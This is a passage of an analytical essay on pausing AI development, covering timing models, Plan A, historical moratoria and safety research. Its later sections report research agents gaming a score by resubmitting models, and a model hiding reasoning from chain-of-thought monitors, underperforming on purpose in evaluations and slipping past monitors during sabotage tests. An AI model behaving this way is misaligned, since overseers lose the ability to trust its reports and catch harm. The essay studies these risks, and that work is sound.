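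Bostrom replied in the comments that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one possible part of a more plausible view and finds it useful to examine one part at a time. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on current amenities than on nuclear waste or climate change. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life.

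Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but anyone using his pause lengths as policy would first need the missing half of the analysis, which would presumably favour longer waits.

The critics also argue that Bostrom leaves out much of what living people want. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. A person-affecting view could count these preferences, since existing people hold them. Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours waiting, but says that concern for ageing parents favours haste and that the two may roughly cancel. He has postponed the analysis that would cover the wish for the world to continue.

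Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, though this is a guess and he cites no survey. He also faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Kulveit had similarly objected that Bostrom's analysis has a social planner decide about the operation without regard for the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but may still want an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

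The results also depend heavily on how much superintelligence is assumed to extend life. If it raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the best wait in the simple timing model would be almost 11 years instead of eight months, given an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. Even someone who accepts the person-affecting view could therefore favour a long pause if they doubted that AI would stop ageing.

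One commenter suggested cryonics, freezing dying people in the hope of reviving them later, as a much safer route to a long life. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to superintelligence, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he took as a further reason to pause as late as possible.

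Another gap is that the model allows only two outcomes, a launch that succeeds or one that kills people. A commenter raised a possible outcome worse than death, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such an outcome would lower the acceptable risk, and how much depends on how likely and how bad one thinks it would be.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 if Washington and Beijing had not intervened. Events then run as follows:

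- **2028.** AI becomes the central issue in the American presidential election, as voters worry about their jobs and about AI systems that design their own successors.
- **2029.** The United States and China sign an agreement, with verification, to prevent a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They share data on AI research and development so that each can check the other.
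- **2030 to 2035.** The two governments limit AI to the level of top human experts.
- **2035 to 2040.** A formal pause keeps AI at that level while work on alignment and safety continues.
- **2040.** Development of superintelligence goes ahead. If alignment were still unsolved, the pause would continue.

Expert-level systems meanwhile take over most of the work that people once did. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains.

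This pause would sacrifice much less than Bostrom's. He would keep the AGI out of general use, which would delay most of its medical benefits. Under Plan A, expert-level AI could work on new treatments throughout the pause. If those treatments lowered mortality enough, a pause of five years or more would be acceptable even under Bostrom's model when the initial risk is high.

Wide use also carries state hazard. To keep the total chance of catastrophe over the five years below 5 percent, that hazard would have to stay under about 0.09 percent a month. This is less than a tenth of the 1 percent a month that the project gives as an example of a limit for one company.

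The restart in 2040 depends on the state of alignment, and the decision falls under a joint American and Chinese regime. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls this regime the linchpin of the plan. Neither government could go ahead alone without breaking the agreement. The plan also calls for AI research ideas to be fully public. In an AI Futures Project discussion, one co-author defended this openness, worrying that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. With the research public, outside experts could challenge a claim that alignment is solved before the two governments act on it, though this is a safeguard only if the governments listen.

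### Why the authors do not choose a full stop

The scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, a complete halt with no planned end. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for preferring Plan A. First, a halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race would resume, perhaps between more hostile powers. Second, a halt cannot stop every covert project, and the risk that one succeeds grows the longer the halt lasts. The authors therefore want alignment research to get as far ahead of general AI research as possible while an agreement holds.

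Both reasons also apply to Plan A, which needs an agreement to last from 2029 to 2040. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year. It would then have a 57 percent chance of lasting 11 years and a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. Plan A has better odds because it is shorter, but if it collapsed, the race would restart among countries that already have expert-level AI and far more computing power, whereas under Plan S they would restart with weaker systems. Plan A is the better choice only if expert-level AI would help safety research more than it would intensify the race.

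The paper does not claim certainty about this. One author said in the discussion that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

Some readers suggested ways to make a full stop more durable. Governments could dismantle the supply chain for AI chips or destroy a large share of existing chips when they sign the agreement, so that they would not immediately resume the race if it collapsed.

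Another reader thought the authors had overlooked the best use of a long halt, making people more intelligent, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. An author replied that people could prepare for superintelligence in other ways, such as making developers prove that their systems are safe or improving public debate, and that enhanced people might simply race faster. The reader considered those other preparations much weaker and suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is. The author also doubted the timing, since making the whole population more intelligent would take at least 30 years and probably more than 60. A small group of enhanced researchers might be possible sooner, but would be a much smaller change.

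### Other criticism of Plan A

Much of the discussion concerns better algorithms. Under Plan A, computing power keeps growing while the governments try to hold back algorithmic improvements. A reader who wants a ban on all new models warned that researchers might still find and publish a far more efficient method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This reader would restrict publication and limit advanced work to people with security clearances. The author who defended openness saw some benefit in such restrictions and would consider them if they gained political support and someone found a way to limit the harm to public debate.

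Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and each could then secretly run superintelligent systems based on it. Restricting publication would keep a dangerous method from small groups, but not from the two governments with the best chance of hiding a large project.

A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, spent months working on the scenario but would prefer a full stop or a variant called Plan A*. Under the variant, governments would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, but more slowly than they would otherwise. The staff member expects that such limits alone could in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The limits would also leave less hardware for anyone who discovered a dangerous algorithm.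 However, the economic boom would be smaller, which might weaken support for the agreement.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned the politics of its scenario, in which leaders in Washington accept by about 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. The reader thinks most politicians treat the two as unrelated, and that a government convinced of the danger would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. American law already provides some of the necessary powers, and a takeover is a simpler campaign promise than a treaty. A takeover would leave the decision to restart with the same government that owned the laboratories, although an agreement with China would still be possible.

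Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject Plan A because they do not believe that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. The plan does not require that belief, but it requires confidence that researchers can solve alignment in the time available. If they cannot, the pause becomes indefinite, in a world that already relies on expert-level AI.

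## Whether a pause would ever end

Critics fear that any pause could become indefinite, even one that governments meant to be short. Matthew Barnett set out this fear at length in *The possibility of an indefinite pause* (2023), his contribution to the debate that Ben West hosted. He was undecided about a brief pause but opposed campaigning for one of unspecified length because it might last for decades.

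### Why governments might keep extending a pause

Matthew Barnett observes that most past moratoria on technology either ended quickly, like the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), or became indefinite bans, as with human cloning. He sees a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

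That range includes bans that governments intend to be open-ended from the start, so it isn't the chance that a temporary pause turns into a lasting one. It also includes restrictions that end after, say, fifteen years. For both reasons, it can't be used as the chance of a permanent pause in the earlier option-value example.

A legislature could ban AI development outright, or it could extend a temporary pause, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. Regulators could also set requirements so strict that they amount to a ban. Matthew Barnett gives the example of American nuclear power, where companies may legally build new plants but capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

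He expects governments to extend a pause by default, mainly because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. Many safety researchers worry that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that companies required to prove safety before release could do so in six months, and he thinks it might take decades or even centuries.

Governments could accept good evidence instead of proof, as they do for most technologies, but hidden intentions weaken ordinary evidence too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of new systems are dangerous, and that 95 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of dangerous ones pass a test. A pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 30 to about 8 percent. If dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 90 percent of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to 29 percent, and an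 official who had to approve a restart would learn almost nothing from it. Lowering the standard of evidence would therefore not be enough unless researchers also found ways to detect deception.

Matthew Barnett also expects people to defend the ban for reasons other than safety. Workers may fear for their jobs, and others may prefer things as they are. Some advocates of stopping already have wider aims. The essay *What happens after we stop AI* includes ideas for social reform during the pause, such as payment for personal data and a right to appeal important decisions to a human. These may be good reforms, but people who want them would have a reason to extend the pause even after AI had become safe.

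His last reason is that a pause may become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasts. Officials who foresee a sudden leap from the overhang may extend the pause, which makes the eventual leap larger and gives their successors a stronger reason to extend it again. Governments could break this cycle by raising the limits in small steps. Matthew Barnett thinks a very slow restart is possible but would have much the same effect as an indefinite ban. That seems too strong, since each step would provide some of the benefits of better AI and some evidence about its dangers.

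### Whether a long pause could hold

Matthew Barnett also argues that a long pause would be very hard to maintain. Governments have failed to abolish tax havens because a country that sets low taxes attracts capital from the others, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more. Training would also become cheap enough for small groups as hardware and methods improved. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose similarly warns that the institutions enforcing a global pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny.

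If countries have such strong reasons to break out, many pauses would end too early, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that governments would keep extending them. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who commented on the essay, thought people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Matthew Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. He also thought people shouldn't advocate an indefinite pause, because it would either fail or require terrible methods to succeed.

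David Manheim questioned what it means for a pause to end. He wanted strong restrictions on dangerous systems to remain in force forever, with governments lifting the pause for one kind of AI at a time, once experts conclude that it can be used safely. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing the laboratory work that leads to better power stations. *What's in a Pause?*, his own essay for the debate, proposed sorting future models into those that governments ban, those that need approval and those that developers may release freely. Matthew Barnett did not object to lasting rules that stop dangerous AI, if people knew how to write them, but he took a moratorium to mean that nobody builds the technology at all.

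### How a pause could backfire

Indefinite extension is one of fourteen ways in which Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Another is the danger of pausing too early and discrediting a later pause. Several others could arise from the campaign alone:

- Governments adopt badly designed rules that add bureaucracy and leave the real risks untouched.
- Governments ignore the warnings, no catastrophe occurs, and people stop listening to those who gave them.
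- The campaign draws attention to the strategic importance of AI, and countries race harder.
- Some campaigners become extreme or violent, and the subject becomes too polarised for careful policy.
- AI companies close ranks to play down the risks, and safety researchers lose funding and influence.

Further harms could follow while a pause was in force:

- Development moves underground, to less scrupulous developers or to less cooperative states.
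- An exemption for national security shifts AI work to the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups.
- Countries cheat, or accuse one another of cheating, and come into conflict.
- The economy falls into recession, and people become more hostile as they compete for limited resources.
- The world remains exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
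- Governments build a strong apparatus to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian.

The remaining danger is an overhang at the restart. In an extreme case, the pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer devices, where nobody could govern it.

Bostrom calls these dangers "quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Some of them, such as cheating and secret development, are good reasons to doubt that governments could achieve an effective pause, but weaker reasons to reject one they could verify. Some of the dangers are also unlikely to occur together. For example, a pause is unlikely to prevent superintelligence forever if development continues in secret.

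Bostrom argues that a tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because development could not continue anywhere, while a loosely enforced ban would leave development to the states least willing to cooperate. He also thinks a national moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Campaigners who build such a movement to win a pause may therefore make the pause harder to end.

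He suggests that decision-makers could keep postponing superintelligence even if they all wanted it eventually. People often give far more weight to immediate downsides than to distant ones. A swimmer who has decided to go in may still hesitate at the edge of cold water, and an ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain this. Officials might similarly postpone the launch each time its date arrived. The delay could also continue indefinitely if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would have personal reasons to wait for decades.

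In Bostrom's own simple timing model, having younger decision-makers lengthens the delay but does not by itself make it endless. In the earlier case of a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about four years if decision-makers have 60 years left to live instead of 40. By then the risk has fallen to 13 percent. Even if people of that age were always in charge, they would launch at that point. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

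### Setting the end in advance

PauseAI replies that advocates can reduce the risk of a permanent ban by stating clearly when development should resume, and by restricting only the largest general models. Lawfare quotes Anthropic making a similar point, that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which AI developers would resume paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

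Even a clear condition for ending a pause does not help if nobody can meet it. Matthew Barnett expects PauseAI's "provably safe" standard to keep a pause in force for decades. Bostrom thinks rules that allow AGI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that governments could specify sensible standards precisely enough.

Another remedy is an expiry date, which changes what happens when the parties disagree. Suppose two governments review a pause and each independently favours a restart with probability 0.7. If both must agree to restart, the chance of a restart is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. If the pause expires unless both agree to extend it, the chance is

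$$1 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.91.$$

An expiry date therefore makes an endless pause much less likely, but it could also force a restart when one government still considers the danger serious. Governments can also ignore or replace an expiry date, as happened with two of the four historical moratoria below.

### Recombinant DNA

By the summer of 1973, biologists had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a common human gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape from laboratories and spread resistance or cancer-causing genes. In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee that included Berg, Baltimore and Boyer published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins.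 The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee admitted it had little experimental data on the hazards. It asked for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew from the start when they would review the pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium.

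About 150 people attended the meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. The participants nevertheless agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. They had realised that geneticists could build weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. They divided experiments into four levels of risk and set precautions for each, which would be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. Some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing Asilomar with later debates about gene editing, therefore describes the original ban as only partially lifted.

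The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, used the Asilomar recommendations for seventeen months, until it issued official guidelines in July 1976. For one class of experiment, the guidelines required bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed legal controls, but none became law. NIH could still withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

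This pause could end while the scientists were still uncertain because its condition allowed them to contain the hazard without fully understanding it. An AI pause with a similar condition might end once developers could reliably confine a system, even if they could not prove that it had good intentions. Unlike a weakened bacterium, however, a highly capable AI system might look for ways around its restrictions.

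The scientists were also judging a pause on their own work, which many of them wanted to resume. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two pioneers of gene cloning, signed the 1974 letter. People who want to resume their work are unlikely to prolong a pause unnecessarily, but they may end it too soon.

### Nuclear testing

In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for one year from the start of test-ban talks, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. He said he would renew the suspension each year if the countries set up a working inspection system and made progress on arms control. Britain made a similar offer. The talks began in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union stopped testing after two more explosions in early November.

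The countries never agreed on an inspection system. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that a network of about 170 land stations could detect most underground explosions. Data from American tests that October showed that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. This finding, which governments learned of during the moratorium, made a treaty harder to negotiate.

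Eisenhower extended the American suspension of nuclear tests to the end of 1959, then declared the United States free to resume but said it would give notice first. The United States did not test for another twenty months, so its pause continued past the expiry date without a formal agreement. France, which had made no promise to suspend testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and ended the moratorium by exploding a bomb on 1 September. It had begun preparing well before the announcement. That autumn it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. President John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would not again offer a moratorium without inspections.

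The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Matthew Barnett counts this case as a moratorium that later became an indefinite ban, but the treaty covered only tests that countries could detect without inspectors on each other's territory, and underground testing continued for decades. The case is stronger evidence that rivals break a pause they cannot verify than that a temporary pause becomes permanent. It also shows that governments can negotiate a narrower and more durable ban after a broad pause has failed.

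### Gain-of-function research

In some gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus more dangerous or more easily transmitted to study how it might evolve. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause did not apply to privately funded or foreign research.

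The government had said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to recommend one, drawing on public meetings at the National Academies and a commissioned study of risks and benefits. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of this research posed risks serious enough to need additional oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause that December, 38 months after it had begun, when its parent department adopted a system for reviewing risky projects before funding them.

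As with recombinant DNA, officials lifted the pause without resolving the dispute about how dangerous the work was. They had met the condition for lifting it by creating a procedure for deciding individual cases. A condition like this protects against endless delay, but a government can meet it with a poor procedure. Critics later complained that the department reviewed only a handful of projects.

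After the Covid-19 pandemic, many more people argued about this research. In May 2024 the government announced a broader oversight policy to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a replacement for that policy within 120 days and told agencies to suspend federally funded gain-of-function research that they considered dangerous, at least until the replacement was ready. The United States had paused, restarted and paused again within eleven years. The second pause was possible because the government still controlled the funding. It would have less control over AI models that companies had already released.

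### German nuclear power

In March 2011, days after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and the German states ordered a three-month shutdown of the country's seven oldest operating reactors. The government also suspended a law, passed months earlier, that had extended the working lives of all German reactors. It promised a safety review during the moratorium.

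The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical advisers, reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure, though some older ones were vulnerable to aircraft crashes. A separate Ethics Commission recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. The government followed that recommendation, and parliament approved a phase-out in June by 513 votes to 79. The seven reactors never restarted, and an eighth, already out of service, also closed for good. The other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy supplies, parliament let the last three run until April 2023.

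Germany's nuclear moratorium fits Matthew Barnett's argument best. The plants did not restart when the three-month limit expired, and their closure became permanent despite a fairly reassuring technical review. But German opposition to nuclear power predated the moratorium. An earlier government had legislated a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel had reversed part of it by extending the plants' operating lives only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium gave politicians a chance to return to a policy that already had wide support. A large majority of elected representatives then chose to make the closures permanent, so it would be misleading to call the result drift.

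The electricity companies had a strong financial interest in reopening their plants but failed to do so. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about 2.4 billion euros to settle their claims over the phase-out. Commercial pressure therefore does not always end a pause, at least when the public can get the same product in other ways.

### Comparing the four moratoria

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear testing | Gain-of-function research | German nuclear power |
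|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Scientists, voluntarily | United States, Britain and Soviet Union | American government, through funding | German federal and state governments |
| Condition for ending it | Better evaluation or containment of hazards | For the United States, one year, renewable if talks and inspections progressed | New federal policy | Three months, with a safety review |
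| How long it lasted | 7 months | 34 months | 38 months | Permanent for the oldest reactors |
| What people had learned | Weakened bacteria could contain much of the risk | Small underground tests were hard to identify | Only a small part of the work posed very serious risks | Reactors were better protected than Fukushima in some respects |
| Who ended or extended it | Asilomar conference | Soviet Union | NIH and its parent department | Government and parliament |
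| What followed | Staged restart under guidelines | Rapid testing, then the partial ban of 1963 | Case-by-case review, then a new suspension in 2025 | Full phase-out by April 2023 |

The pauses on nuclear tests and German reactors had fixed end dates, and both lasted past them. The first ended when one side resumed testing, and the second became permanent. Officials or scientists lifted the other two under rules that set a condition people could meet and a process for reaching a decision. This suggests that a fixed date protects less against an indefinite pause than it appears to when political opinion has changed or negotiations are unfinished. However, the scientists and research agencies that ended those two pauses also wanted research to continue, which may explain the outcome better than the wording of the conditions does.

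The cases give mixed support to the mechanisms Matthew Barnett describes. Germany's case shows how people with broader aims can make a temporary measure permanent. But nobody required proof of safety before recombinant DNA or gain-of-function research resumed. Fear of a sudden jump in capability does not appear to have prolonged any of the four pauses. During the test moratorium, fear that a rival was preparing in secret gave governments a reason to resume.

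Matthew Barnett chose these four cases to illustrate different outcomes, so they don't imply a one-in-four chance that a pause becomes permanent. Adding the long-standing bans on human cloning would raise the share of permanent pauses, while adding other short research pauses would lower it. A list of moratoria also leaves out proposals that nobody adopted.

Most of the cases lacked the commercial pressure that an AI pause would face. The Asilomar participants noted that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, and gain-of-function research depended heavily on public money. German power companies had profits to protect, but the country could buy electricity from other sources. AI developers would still be selling existing systems during a pause, so they would have the money to lobby for a restart and a reason to prepare for it. That makes an endless pause less likely than the German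 case might suggest, and an early or secret restart more likely than the two research moratoria might.

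## Whether safety research would catch up

Researchers disagree about how much they could learn about safety during a pause. Some think useful safety work needs the most capable models, so researchers would learn little from a pause at low capability. Others think much of the work mainly needs time.

### What needs a stronger model and what needs time

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, because researchers could then work on the real system, running it in confinement and slowly making it more capable while they looked for ways it fails. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) also places more value on time later in AI development, since smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance. According to Gan, Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

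Recent history gives this view some support. Many developers now watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Researchers could hardly have developed that method before companies built models that reason in this way.

Other work depends less on having a stronger model. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates experiments, direct work on particular systems, and conceptual research, which covers what developers should aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI agents to take over many of the experiments fairly soon, but he counts the design of benchmarks (standard tests) as conceptual and often the hardest part. Researchers can work on theory and better tests before a future system exists, but they can't work directly on that system until it does. Those who work on interpretability,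 the study of what happens inside a model, also have plenty to study already, because they can't yet fully explain existing models.

Institutions also need time. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and it accepts that this takes more preparation than a simple rule about compute. Both sides can therefore agree that some work could go ahead during an early pause, though they disagree about how much of the danger it would remove.

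### Automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on what existing models can contribute. The study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an alignment researcher. Each team of five AI agents tried to correct one of ten known failures in a small open model. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

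Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or use test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities did not count.

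The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering one test and neglecting the others.

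For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through open-ended conversations. Some gains were modest. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

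Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour in model charges, compared with 150 dollars for a human.

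Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities, which suggests that first attempts often fail and that being able to revise matters a lot. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better.

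The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, which built on published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though they ran this test only once. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no difference. The agents were evidently good at applying and combining known methods, which is a narrower skill than working out what could go wrong in a new kind of system.

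In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best corrected version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The result offers some hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for performance on Petri, so the score may overstate how well the corrected model would behave elsewhere.

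Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), leaves "well-characterized" out of its title. That qualification is important because an agent needs a reliable score to improve on, and nobody has one for many alignment problems.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that without such a score, even honest AI systems doing research may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They could catch this because they had fixed the rules and tests in advance, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid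 detection.

These results weaken the claim that researchers would learn little during a pause at 2026 capability levels. Existing models can already do a lot of useful experimental work cheaply, and a company that stopped training stronger ones would have far more compute for it. But some dangerous failures may be too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them. Others may appear only when agents work for days, which makes every experiment on them slow. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A pause would stop capability from pulling further ahead and give the slow experiments time to finish.

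### When a safety method stops working

Knowledge about one generation of models may be less useful for the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged that its chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that monitorability fell at most output lengths.

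The evidence has limits. Most of it comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide its behaviour, and the company found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text. Astra also did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment evaluations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

It is hard to know how reassuring the lower number of flags is, because the model has also become better at avoiding detection. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It noted that the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring both affect how the results should be read. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest at the frontier, so the findings also no longer concern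 OpenAI's newest model.

OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training or continued scaling might make chains of thought less informative, and proposed a set of tests to track this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that the test results depend on the monitor as well as the model. Researchers might therefore recover some of the lost monitorability with better monitors, even if the model stays the same.

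Design changes could make the loss much larger. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work outside the written text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

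Supporters of a late pause can argue that years spent perfecting chain-of-thought monitors would be of little use if the next design made the chain of thought uninformative. Supporters of an early pause can answer that developers lost some of their ability to monitor models by moving ahead. If developers had stopped earlier, they would still have had the more readable models, and time to develop methods that do not rely on the chain of thought, which OpenAI now says it needs. The strength of the argument for a late pause depends on how much safety knowledge carries over from one AI model to the next, which is one of the quantities in Gan's economic model.

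### Gan's model of safety productivity

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers a future period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

A company divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. More compute speeds up capability research, but with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Stronger models also speed up the research, and by the end it is ten times as fast for the same compute.

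Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge $S$, which lowers the danger from every later model. Let $h$ be the state hazard before any such knowledge and $k$ the step hazard per unit of progress. The monthly hazard is then

$$(h + k \times \text{speed of progress}) \times e^{-S}.$$

Each addition of about 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, each month of it lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Gan calls the safety productivity that produces this rate the "fitted" value, because he chose it to match other assumptions.

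In Gan's model, moving all compute to safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute given to safety research. All compute is twenty times the usual share, so learning is multiplied by $0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{20} \approx 2.74$. If all compute went to customers during a pause, learning would still continue at half its usual speed.

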